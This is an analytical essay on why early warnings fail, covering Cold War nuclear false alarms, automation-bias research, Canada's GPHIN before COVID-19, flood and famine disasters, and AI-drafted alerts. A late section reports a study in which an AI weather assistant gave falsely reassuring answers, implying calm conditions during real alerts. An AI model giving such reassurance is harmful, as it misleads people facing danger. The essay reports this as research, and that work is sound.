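During the Cold War, people had minutes to decide whether a computer's warning of a nuclear attack was false. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps 10. The warning computers followed fixed rules and used no AI.

The best sources on the two American cases are official investigations, mainly *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) and *NORAD's Missile Warning System* by the General Accounting Office (1981), Congress's audit agency. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group, later published declassified military documents in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Evidence on the Soviet case comes mostly from the memories of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov,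 whom Hoffman interviewed for *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (Washington Post, 1999).

| Date | What the system showed | Evidence against an attack | Time taken to judge it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | Satellites and radars had detected no launches | About 6 minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | Two missiles from submarines, then changing numbers | Command centres' displays disagreed, and sensors had detected nothing | A few minutes |
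| 26 September 1983 | One US missile, then four more | Five missiles made no sense as a first strike, and ground radar had not confirmed them | About 5 minutes |

In 1979, simulated attack data from a test got into the live computers of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles. Officers contacted the sensor sites and learned that none had detected a launch, but fighter aircraft had already taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without the president. The Air Force later built a separate facility so that staff would not have to test software on the live system.

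In 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages to the other command centres in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected no missiles. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

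In his memoir *From the Shadows*, former CIA director Robert Gates describes how an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call reporting that the Soviets had launched 220 missiles. The aide then called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates heard the story second-hand, and historians are unsure which of the false alarms it describes.

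Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the alert. Petrov could not order a counterattack, but he could tell his superiors that the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not much trust the new system. He later said his confidence at the time was about 50–50.

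The American cases suggest that keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve what the machine proposes, helps when that person can check independent evidence. Officers could reject the alarms because they could ask the sensor sites, which did not depend on the faulty data or the faulty chip. If they had seen only the 1979 display, they would have had little reason to doubt it, since the test data simulated a real attack. These cases therefore don't show that a human in the loop is enough, although people often tell these stories as proof that it is.

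Petrov is a better example of human judgment succeeding without much independent evidence. But an officer who thinks the odds are even will sometimes make the opposite choice. Nobody knows how often the same officers would have dismissed a true alarm, because no real attack came during the Cold War and even an officer who rejected every alarm would have been right each time.

People still need independent evidence when they use AI, but some of the clues in these cases will probably be missing. In 1980 the numbers on the screens changed from moment to moment and differed between command centres, which was a sign of a broken machine. A language model's mistakes usually appear in a consistent, plausible account, more like the 1979 test data. Commanders who receive such an account need to see the cargo manifest or the intercepted message itself. They may also need someone experienced enough to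 find the account odd. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" that helps them identify rare exceptions.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In late February 2026, a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. This was a targeting failure rather than a warning failure, but here too evidence that contradicted the military's information did not reach the people who needed it. Software had generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war. Air Force Times, citing CNN, reports that US Central Command had used outdated data that did not show the school, according to people briefed on preliminary findings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found the military had missed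 an analyst's note identifying the school and that its computer systems did not communicate with each other.

Critics blamed overreliance on AI for a deadly strike on a school in Iran. Former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign instead blamed people, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Both may be partly right. People were responsible for keeping the data current and checking the targets, but software that produces hundreds of coordinates in a day leaves them less time to check each one.

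### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking when it gives no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both forms in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students performed a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that alerted them to events and recommended actions. The researchers told them that the instruments were fully reliable but the aid was not. Students without the aid responded to 97 per cent of events on the instruments, while students with it responded to only 59 per cent of events when it gave no alert. They followed its recommendations about 65 per cent of the time when the instruments contradicted them.

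Skill at a task only partly protects people from being misled by AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 45 per cent.

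Experiments with language models have produced similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received correct advice scored 85 per cent on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 per cent. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, which included checking its output.

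*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 paper by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School, reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some puzzles and wrong ones to others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with working alone. Access also made people more confident, even when the chatbot had misled them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

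Given those figures, if the chatbot is right in a share a of cases, consulting it brings an average gain of 25a − 15(1 − a) points, which is positive whenever a is above 37.5 per cent. Most good tools easily exceed that threshold on ordinary questions. In a warning system, however, the harm from one wrong answer about a rare danger may outweigh the benefit of many right answers about ordinary days.

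Evidence on national security is more limited. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with no training in this military task and nothing at stake.

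Officers' opinions of AI are a poor guide to what they would do with it. Lushenko (2023) surveyed officers at two US war colleges for *AI and the future of warfare* and found that they could support using AI-enhanced weapons they did not trust. An officer might give a sceptical answer in a survey and still follow an AI system's recommendation on a night shift. Governments would learn much more from experiments that give working intelligence analysts wrong summaries from a current language model, with the original documents a click away.

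### What makes people check

A second person may not catch an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews made as many errors, both in missing problems the automation didn't flag and in following its wrong advice. Crew members may have relied on the machine or on each other. If an agency requires two signatures on a warning, the second adds little when both people have read only the same AI summary.

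In the same experiment, training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but no more likely to notice an event that the machine did not report. Missing an unreported event is the more serious failure for early warning, because a wrong recommendation at least gives people something to question. To find an event that the machine missed, they have to keep watching the instruments on days when it reports nothing.

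Accountability has produced better results. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, the students checked more and made fewer errors of both kinds (*Accountability and automation bias*, 2000). Payment and feedback have been less effective for people using chatbots. Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This improved their results overall, but wrong answers from the chatbot still made them less accurate.

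Some designs make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with 199 people, including one that required users to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation. The designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than showing an explanation did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that chooses its software by user satisfaction may well choose a less effective design.

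It also helps if the model's answers include expressions of doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some errors. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged a model's accuracy better when its wording matched its actual level of confidence. This works only if the doubt is informative, since a warning on every answer would just add to alert fatigue. In the Chinese ship case, expressions of doubt would not have helped the commanders if the second use of AI had removed them along with the chatbot's original wording.

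### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct answers from AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only the usual reference works scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors who did not have it. Some doctors may have asked it poor questions, but many evidently did not use a better answer that was available to them.

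Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found much the same among radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The AI system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the system had examined the same X-rays.

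One bad experience with a model can put people off using it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes experiments in which people forgave a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

In a warning system, this kind of rejection can cause a miss. Before Hurricane Isaias, for example, a forecaster who had stopped trusting AI after an earlier mistake might have ignored Google DeepMind's more accurate track forecast. Telling staff to be more sceptical of AI would lead them to reject more of its errors, but also more of its accurate forecasts. Staff need a way to tell the two apart, such as a record of how often the tool has been right about similar events, or evidence that the tool did not produce.

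## Correct warnings that nobody acted on

A system can detect a danger, describe it correctly and send the warning in time, and people may still do nothing. An official may fail to pass the warning on. A mayor may read that 150 mm of rain is coming and not know which streets it will flood. People may not believe the warning, or nobody may have the authority to act on it. Those with the authority may decide that acting would cost too much.

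Better detection does little to help when authorities fail to act on warnings. Suppose a flood service gives timely warning of 80 per cent of dangerous floods, and the authorities act on half of its warnings. They protect people from 40 per cent of dangerous floods. A perfect detector would raise that to 50 per cent. If the authorities instead acted on 90 per cent of the warnings from the old detector, they would protect people from 72 per cent.

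### Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network

The Public Health Agency of Canada runs the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which searches news in nine languages for signs of health threats. An independent panel reviewed the network after COVID-19 and published two reports in 2021, the *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* and the *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report*.

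On an ordinary day the software collects about 7,000 articles, removes duplicates, sorts and translates the rest, scores them for relevance, and filters out about half. A team of analysts (11 in early 2021) reads the remaining 3,500, adds 1,000 to 1,500 to a database, and chooses five to ten for a Daily Report to just under 500 Canadian officials. The system has used machine learning since 2004, but only to sort and translate.

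For urgent signals, the analysts also send an Alert, an email with a link to a single article. It goes to 982 people, more than half of them outside Canada, and the analysts use it only to notify them that something may deserve their attention.

The network almost stopped issuing Alerts in 2019. It had issued 887 in 2009, the year of swine flu, 198 in 2013, and between 21 and 90 in most other years of the decade. It issued one in 2019, in May, and two in 2020, in August and November. Early in 2019, managers had begun requiring a vice-president to approve Alerts, without explaining how the new procedure would work. The panel found no document showing who had asked for the change or why. Some senior leaders had worried that foreign readers would mistake an Alert for the Canadian government's official position. Some of the managers directly above the network could not say what Alerts were for.

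The panel's timeline shows that Canada had not switched off its own early warning of COVID-19, although The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, reported in July 2020 that the alert system had gone quiet before the pandemic.

| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 December 2019, 10:30 pm | The analyst on duty finds news of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan |
| 31 December | The Daily Report cites two articles about it |
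| 1 January 2020, shortly after 9 am | The agency's president and the chief public health officer receive a Special Report; the president informs the health minister's office and other departments |
| 2 January | The chief public health officer notifies the provinces' chief medical officers |
| 3 January | The agency asks WHO for more information |
| 25 January | Canada announces its first confirmed case |

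The signal took about 35 hours to get from a night-shift analyst to the head of the agency, over New Year's Eve. The panel saw no evidence that the network could have detected the outbreak earlier. The analysts had searched the previous months of data for missed signs and found none. Their review of their own work is weak evidence alone, but BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses AI, and ProMED, a network of volunteer experts that uses no AI, both found the outbreak on the same day as the network. If clear reports had been in the news a week before, at least one of the three would probably have detected them, so reading the news faster would not have helped much.

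Analysts told the panel that they felt less free than before to exchange information with colleagues abroad, who can hear of an outbreak before any newspaper does. These informal contacts might have given earlier warning of the outbreak in Wuhan, but that is speculation.

The loss of Alerts left GPHIN's foreign subscribers without an early signal about COVID-19 directly from Canada, because GPHIN never issued an Alert for it and they do not receive the Daily Report. They had to rely on other services, but the damage was probably small on this occasion because ProMED alone sends its reports to nearly 80,000 people.

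A bigger problem came after the detection. GPHIN only reports that something has happened. Other parts of the agency assess the risk, including how far it might spread, and decide what Canada should do. The panel found that GPHIN was poorly connected to this work and that no team coordinated it. The agency assigned each assessment according to the disease or how it spread, so there could be nobody responsible for a disease of unknown origin. An on-call medical officer used to handle such cases, but that programme no longer existed. After a critical audit in 2008, officials promised a risk assessment framework by 2009, but the panel was still asking for an integrated system in 2021.

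Canada's Auditor General found that the agency's initial assessments of COVID-19 did not consider the risk of a pandemic. Ten weeks passed between the detection of the outbreak in Wuhan's news and Canada's first death from the disease, on 9 March. A January assessment that took the risk of a pandemic seriously could have changed what the country did in those ten weeks, while detecting the outbreak two days earlier would have added only two days. The panel recommended a dedicated Risk Assessment Office. It also wanted better software, but warned that "technology will not solve obstacles of authority or mandate".

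### The Ahr valley, Somalia and Valencia

In three other disasters, warnings also came before most of the deaths, but efforts to relay or act on them failed at different points. AI played little or no part in any of these disasters.

| | Ahr valley, Germany | Somalia | Valencia, Spain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First warnings | Several days before 14 July 2021 | From August 2010 | About 7:30 am on 29 October 2024 |
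| Escalation | Highest flood warning late in the afternoon of 14 July | Warning of possible famine, March 2011 | Crisis committee meets at 5 pm |
| Main official response | District orders evacuation after 11 pm | Funding rises after the UN declares famine on 20 July 2011 | Alert to mobile phones at 8:11 pm |
| Deaths | 134 | About 258,000 | More than 220 |

Forecasts of the Ahr valley flood were more accurate for the weather and the wider region than for the small river itself. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke, who helped to develop the European flood forecasting system, said the flood matched the forecasts in scale and location. She wrote in Global Issues' *Europe’s Catastrophic Flooding Was Forecast Well in Advance* (2021) that she was very surprised so many people died. But the European system concentrates on large rivers, and its role in warning basins smaller than 2,000 square kilometres,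 such as the Ahr's, was still unclear a year later, according to Helmholtz Klima's *One year after the flood*. On the day, the river at Altenahr rose faster than forecast. Reichstein and colleagues write that some flood models failed because they left out debris, which blocked bridges and pushed the water higher.

So the district had a good rain forecast but a poor idea of the flooding the rain would cause. The official hazard maps could not make up for this. *Causes of the exceptionally high number of fatalities in the Ahr valley*, by Rhein and Kreibich, used the public prosecutor's files on the deaths and found that 75 per cent of the victims died outside the mapped hazard zones. The maps were based on river measurements that began in the 1940s, so they left out destructive floods in 1804 and 1910. Residents also relied on their memory of a "100-year flood" in 2016, which they had coped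 with. ClimateChangePost reports that few of those who received a warning in 2021 expected a threat to their lives.

The district's eventual evacuation order covered only the area within 50 metres of the river. By then the water had destroyed houses in the upper valley. Hours later it reached Sinzig, near the river's mouth, and drowned 12 residents of a home for people with disabilities. Saving them did not require a forecast, because people upstream had already seen the flood.

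Politicians still disagree about who was to blame. A committee of the state parliament interviewed 226 witnesses and wrote a 2,100-page report, according to the disaster-reduction association DKKV. Aussiedlerbote's *Thousands of pages on disaster* reports that the governing parties stressed the failings of the former district administrator, while the opposition also criticised the state government. The same storm hit the neighbouring state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where a preliminary report found that warnings had got lost between levels of government, according to The Irish Times' *German flood report finds political failings*.

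In Somalia, decision-makers received the warnings and largely understood them. The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and a UN food security unit for Somalia had warned of a worsening crisis since August 2010. In March 2011 they warned that famine was possible in places if the spring rains failed. The rains failed, but donors gave large sums only after the UN declared a famine in July. The two organisations later commissioned a study, which estimated 258,000 deaths, about half of them children under five. UN officials have often said that half of the victims died before the declaration.

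Donors had reasons to hesitate. Al-Shabaab, an armed group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, controlled most of the south. Aid agencies feared prosecution under US law if food reached the group, and the World Food Programme had suspended work in much of the area in January 2010 because of threats and demands for payment. More accurate rainfall forecasts would not have removed any of these obstacles.

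A simple model shows why officials wait even when the expected losses justify acting. Let p be the probability of disaster, F the blame an official would get for acting when nothing happens, and B the blame for failing to act before a disaster. An official who wants to minimise blame acts only when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + B)

If the two kinds of blame are equal, the official's threshold for acting is 50 per cent. Under the cost–loss rule described earlier, a country that could prevent a loss fifty times as large as the cost should act at 2 per cent. The official therefore has reason to ignore warnings between 2 and 50 per cent, even though the country would benefit from acting on them. In Somalia in early 2011, F included a possible charge of financing terrorism, and B was small because few people outside the region were paying attention. The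 famine declaration removed the doubt about p and made inaction embarrassing. Anticipatory action, in which a forecast triggers the payment, is meant to avoid this problem.

In Valencia the delay lasted hours. Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for rain at about half past seven in the morning. The University of Valencia had already cancelled the day's classes the evening before, a small step that it could take by itself. The regional government, which was responsible for civil protection, convened its crisis committee at five in the afternoon. The committee was worried mainly about a dam on another river while water was pouring down the Poyo, a ravine that is dry for most of the year, towards crowded suburbs south of the city.

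The alert reached people's phones at 8:11 pm, when many were already in the water. It told them to avoid travelling, but many of the victims died on ground floors and in garages, where they needed advice to go upstairs. A judge investigating the deaths concluded in 2025 that the alert was late and its content was wrong.

An alert sent on time can also fail to arrive. A study by the research organisation RAND (discussed by its researchers on The Alerting Authority's *Do Alerts Really Work?*) found that 91 per cent of people in the United States received a national test alert on their phones, and that people in rural areas were less likely to get it. Flash floods leave the least time to send a second alert in places such as camps and farms along small rivers.

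### How hindsight makes warnings look clearer

All these accounts share a bias. Investigators start with a disaster and search backwards for signs of it, which they nearly always find, but they don't examine the signs that no disaster followed.

In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Fischhoff also told some of them which outcome had supposedly occurred. They rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. This effect is called hindsight bias, and members of an inquiry are as prone to it as anyone.

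Looking only at warnings that proved correct makes hindsight bias worse. GPHIN's analysts put five to ten articles in each Daily Report, or 1,250 to 2,500 a year if they produce 250 reports. The item about pneumonia in Wuhan was one of these. An official reading it on New Year's Eve didn't know, as readers do today, that it was the one that mattered. It was a few lines about an unexplained illness in a distant city, and most such illnesses never reach Canada.

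The same correction applies to the 2021 floods in Germany. A few weeks earlier, a similar storm in the north-east of the country had done almost no harm, and a mayor who had evacuated a town before it would have looked foolish. Prosecutors in Koblenz closed their investigation of the former Ahr district administrator in 2024. They found serious faults in the district's disaster management but could not prove that a different response would have saved particular lives.

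Hindsight bias greatly weakens the claim that Canada should have recognised a pandemic on 31 December. It matters less in Sinzig, where the flood was visible upstream for hours, in Valencia, where the highest warning had been in force since the morning, and in Somalia, where warnings were repeated and grew stronger over 11 months. A fair way to judge each case is to count how often warnings of equal strength were followed by a disaster. If one in ten was, and the precaution cost a hundredth of the loss, the failure to act was a mistake whatever happened afterwards.

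Agencies rarely keep the records needed to compare correct warnings with false alarms. Forecasting software can store every probability it produces, including those for days when nothing happened, so delegating forecasts to AI could make it easier to judge past decisions fairly.

### From a forecast to useful advice

AI could help most directly where people don't understand what a forecast means for them. Using the Ahr flood as an example, Reichstein and colleagues suggest that machine learning could forecast the river's flow, the flooded area and the movement of debris together. They also suggest that language models could give crisis staff the critical information and send messages in several languages. The paper describes what AI might have done but doesn't test it, and several of the researchers work for Amazon Web Services, which sells the computing such systems need. A model trained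 on the old hazard maps would also have put most of the victims outside the danger zone.

Telling people about local consequences may not be enough either. The same paper cites early studies in which warnings that described the likely impact made little difference, apparently because they included no instructions. Valencia's alert did include an instruction, but not the one that people in a flooding garage needed.

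The wording of alerts could be much better. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5 per cent of the US phone alerts studied were complete, meaning that they named the source, the hazard, the place, the time and the action to take. The alert researcher Jeannette Sutton testified in December 2025 that neighbouring US jurisdictions use different terms for similar instructions, such as "Go Status" in one and "evacuation order" in another. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* (Snair, Miller and Erwin) gives an invented but realistic alert about an ammonia leak that orders people to "initiate SIP protocols", which means they should stay indoors.

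A language model can easily turn that into plain English and check that all five elements are present. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most US emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that experts think its use is already widespread. It also describes an emergency manager in Alabama who asked a chatbot for a graphic during Hurricane Isaias to get people to take the local danger seriously. The graphic showed where a "sting jet" of violent wind might strike the coast. It was clear and persuasive, but a meteorologist noticed that it was wrong.

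Translation can change the advice in a warning. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI translated "doorway" into Spanish as *puerta*, the ordinary word for a door, and most participants then chose the wrong action. A human translator can make the same mistake, but an agency that sends AI translations in 20 languages may have nobody on duty who can read most of them.

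People also ask chatbots directly whether they are in danger. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude with 69 cases taken from real US weather alerts. When the assistant had no access to the alerts, 26 of its 69 answers (38 per cent) gave false reassurance. These answers implied that conditions were calm, though none denied that there was an alert. Instructing the assistant to disclose that it could not see alerts did not reduce that number, which was then 31 of 69.

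When the assistant had access to the alerts, it stopped giving false reassurance. But under a neutral prompt it then raised some alarm in 87.5 per cent of the 32 cases where no alert was in force, which over time would teach users to ignore it. A more carefully written prompt avoided both errors. The study was small and one person judged all the answers, but it suggests that the result depends heavily on the data and instructions developers provide. Agencies that plan to check their assistants with software also have reason for caution, because an automatic search for telltale phrases missed 53 of the 57 falsely reassuring answers.

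### Whether people trust AI warnings

A clear and accurate warning does not help if people do not believe it, and the evidence on trust in AI is mixed. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. They trusted warnings most, and were most inclined to protect themselves, when both sources agreed. When the sources conflicted, participants tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

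By contrast, Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication, describes an American study of wording in which people often found AI-generated emergency messages more credible than those written by humans. The human messages made people feel safer, which one of the researchers thought might make them less inclined to prepare. These results are compatible, because AI can write a better message than an official and still be trusted less as the sender. An agency could draft alerts with AI and send them under its own name.

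Agencies that use AI to write warnings must decide whether to tell the public. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people who read public health messages. Those who were told at the start that AI had written a message found it less credible and retained 17 per cent less of the information. Those who were told afterwards lost trust in the organisation that had sent it. Readers who were not told did not suspect that AI was involved. An official who wants people to evacuate immediately therefore has a reason not to mention AI, but the agency loses trust if a journalist later reveals its use.

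Disclosing that a message came from an AI may not always make it less effective. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that the labels did not make public policy arguments less persuasive to 1,601 Americans. This may not hold for evacuation orders, because a reader can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it, while someone ordered to leave home at night can't check the river and has to rely on the sender.

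Nearly all this research measures opinions and intentions in people who were in no danger, and greater trust may not lead to action. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) had AI models pass texts about artificial sweeteners to one another. Readers found the resulting versions more credible than the originals, even when the originals were full of caveats, but they were no more willing to change what they consumed. If the same is true of warnings, AI could make them sound more authoritative without making people more likely to evacuate.

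### The person behind the warning

Better wording in a warning can't replace the chance to telephone a known expert and ask how sure they are, what similar cases looked like, and what they would do. The expert can also notice that nobody has replied and try someone else. Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes*, by researchers at University College London, argues that warnings depend on relationships, clear authority and trust that people build up long before an emergency. It gives the 1985 eruption of the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz as one example of impressive expertise that did not lead to action.

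GPHIN shows the advantage of having staff who can warn officials in more than one way. Under its present procedure, an analyst who wants to issue an Alert justifies it in person to a director. In December 2019 Alerts were barely in use, but the staff had other ways to reach senior officials. They put the news from Wuhan in the Daily Report, began extra monitoring, and produced a Special Report on a public holiday. If the agency had delegated the whole task to software that could only issue Alerts, the change in approval rules might have stopped the warning completely.

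Even an expert's support does not guarantee that anyone will act on a warning. The same analysts could not get the Alerts restored in 2019, and famine specialists briefed donors on Somalia in person for months without getting an adequate response. Experts also get tired, retire, and misjudge whom to call. In a small country with no specialist in floods or new diseases, an AI system that explains forecasts in the local language would replace nobody and would improve on a bulletin that no one could interpret. Institutions lose the most when they use AI to replace trusted analysts they already have.

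Officials who have to act on AI advice also want to know who will be responsible if it proves wrong. Municipal staff asked this during a pilot of Climate RADAR, a disaster-warning system. The developers responded by recording the time, model version and data sources of every recommendation. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) reports that this increased trust, to an average of 4.4 out of 5. Such a log lets an inquiry reconstruct what the system recommended. It may also change how officials weigh the risk of blame, since they can't ignore a recorded warning and later claim there was none. But a mayor who evacuates a town on the system's advice, and sees no flood, will still have to justify the decision to voters without the help of a forecaster who had signed the warning and could explain it.

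## Several systems that make the same mistake

An institution can guard against many of the failures described so far by adding another system. If one system misses or misreads an outbreak, another may get it right. How much this helps depends less on the number of systems than on their independence, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely.

### Three channels and a shared cause

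Suppose that three channels each miss 30 per cent of dangerous events. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss the same event is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7 per cent. Now suppose that half of each channel's misses have a shared cause. For instance, all three may rely on the same newspapers, which print nothing about 15 per cent of events. Every channel misses those. Each channel also misses a share q of the remaining 85 per cent for reasons of its own, and its total is still 30 per cent, so

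0.15 + 0.85 × q = 0.30

which gives q = 0.176. The chance that all three miss is then

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176³ = 0.155

or about 15.5 per cent, nearly six times as high, although each channel on its own is as good as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that makes several supposedly separate channels fail together. A fourth channel that relied on the same newspapers would hardly help, because the 15 per cent would remain.

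Extra channels also produce extra false alarms. Suppose that each of the three has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If they are independent and the agency issues a warning whenever any one of them raises an alarm, its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. If it waits until two of the three agree, the rate falls to

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent. But the agency now misses every event that at least two channels miss, which is

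3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

or 21.6 per cent of them. The table adds what happens if half of each channel's false alarms also have a shared cause, such as a planted news story.

| Rule for warning | Misses, independent channels | Misses, half from a shared cause | False positives, independent channels | False positives, half from a shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 15.5% | 3% | 2% |
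| Two of three | 21.6% | 22% | 0.03% | 0.5% |

A shared cause therefore has the largest effect on the kind of error the agency chose its rule to avoid. An agency that acts on any alarm to avoid misses gets almost six times as many misses as it expected, and one that waits for agreement to avoid false alarms gets about 17 times as many false alarms as it expected.

Shared errors have just as large an effect on how far an alarm can be trusted. If the event happens in 1 week out of 1,000, about 6.5 per cent of a single channel's alarms are real. When at least two independent channels raise an alarm, the share is 72 per cent. If half of the channels' misses and false alarms have a shared cause, the share falls to 13 per cent. An official who sees two systems agree without knowing that they share a source will be far too sure that the alarm is real.

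### Seven systems searching for bird flu

*Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2013) measured how much real systems gain when agencies pool them. It covered seven event-based surveillance systems, including GPHIN, HealthMap and ProMED. Three were fully automatic, and people checked at least part of the output of the other four. The study tested them on 29 events involving A/H5N1 bird flu in March 2010, 14 in humans and 15 in animals. A system got credit for an event only if it had the news before WHO or the World Organisation for Animal Health published it.

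| | Detection rate | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems measured | 6 | 7 |
| Range for single systems | 31% to 38% | 38% to 72% |
| All systems combined | 72% | 93% |
| Events that every system missed | 8 of 29 | 2 of 29 |

The detection rate and sensitivity measure different things. For the detection rate, the researchers went through the 788 items that six of the systems had produced that month, much as an analyst on duty would. They left out GPHIN because they could not extract its data in a usable form. For sensitivity, they started from the 29 known events and searched each system by hand for the earliest mention, with no date limit.

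Sensitivity is higher partly because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Sensitivity also includes reports from before March, which the detection rate leaves out, so the detection rate is probably too low. Sensitivity measures what the systems contained rather than what a busy analyst would have noticed.

Pooling helped because the systems missed different events. For six of the 29 events, only one system had early news. HealthMap's sensitivity was 79 per cent for human cases and 47 per cent for animal outbreaks, while GPHIN's was 29 per cent and 53 per cent. The researchers could not explain these differences and did not compare the systems' languages or sources. The most likely reasons are that the systems searched different material and that people or software selected from it differently.

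The combined system also detected events an average of 10.2 days before the official report, compared with 7.8 days for the fastest single system. But it required a great deal of reading, since only 21 of the 788 items, or 3 per cent, were timely first reports of a real event. Many of the others were duplicates, which software could remove.

Even so, the systems were not independent. If they had been, all six would have missed about two of the 29 events, based on the product of the miss rates implied by their detection rates. All six actually missed eight. Some of that excess may come from the March cutoff, which would have counted against every system at once. The sensitivity figures have no such cutoff, and multiplying those seven miss rates gives an expected 0.1 events missed by every system, compared with two in reality. Two events in one month are weak evidence, but a lack of early coverage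 in newspapers or on websites is an obvious reason for every system to miss the same outbreak.

These systems used much simpler software than today's AI, but the arithmetic and the reason pooling worked still apply. If seven agencies kept their separate sources but used the same language model to select articles, a single error by the model could cause all seven to miss an article.

Systems can also lose independence when one feeds into another. EIOS takes in reports from HealthMap, so a ministry that consults both does not have two fully independent sources. Even unlinked systems may depend on the same news, which would explain why GPHIN, BlueDot and ProMED all found the Wuhan outbreak on the same day.

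### AI models that fail on the same cases

In their study of record-breaking weather, Zhang and colleagues noted whether each forecast exceeded the local record, then checked how closely the results of different models matched. The results were positively correlated for every pair of AI models. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the same biases from their shared training data, ERA5.

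That correlation alone does not prove shared mistakes, because two good models would also match if they correctly forecast the same records. But the AI models also shared a tendency to underestimate records. Averaging their forecasts would not have removed it, because averaging cancels only errors in opposite directions.

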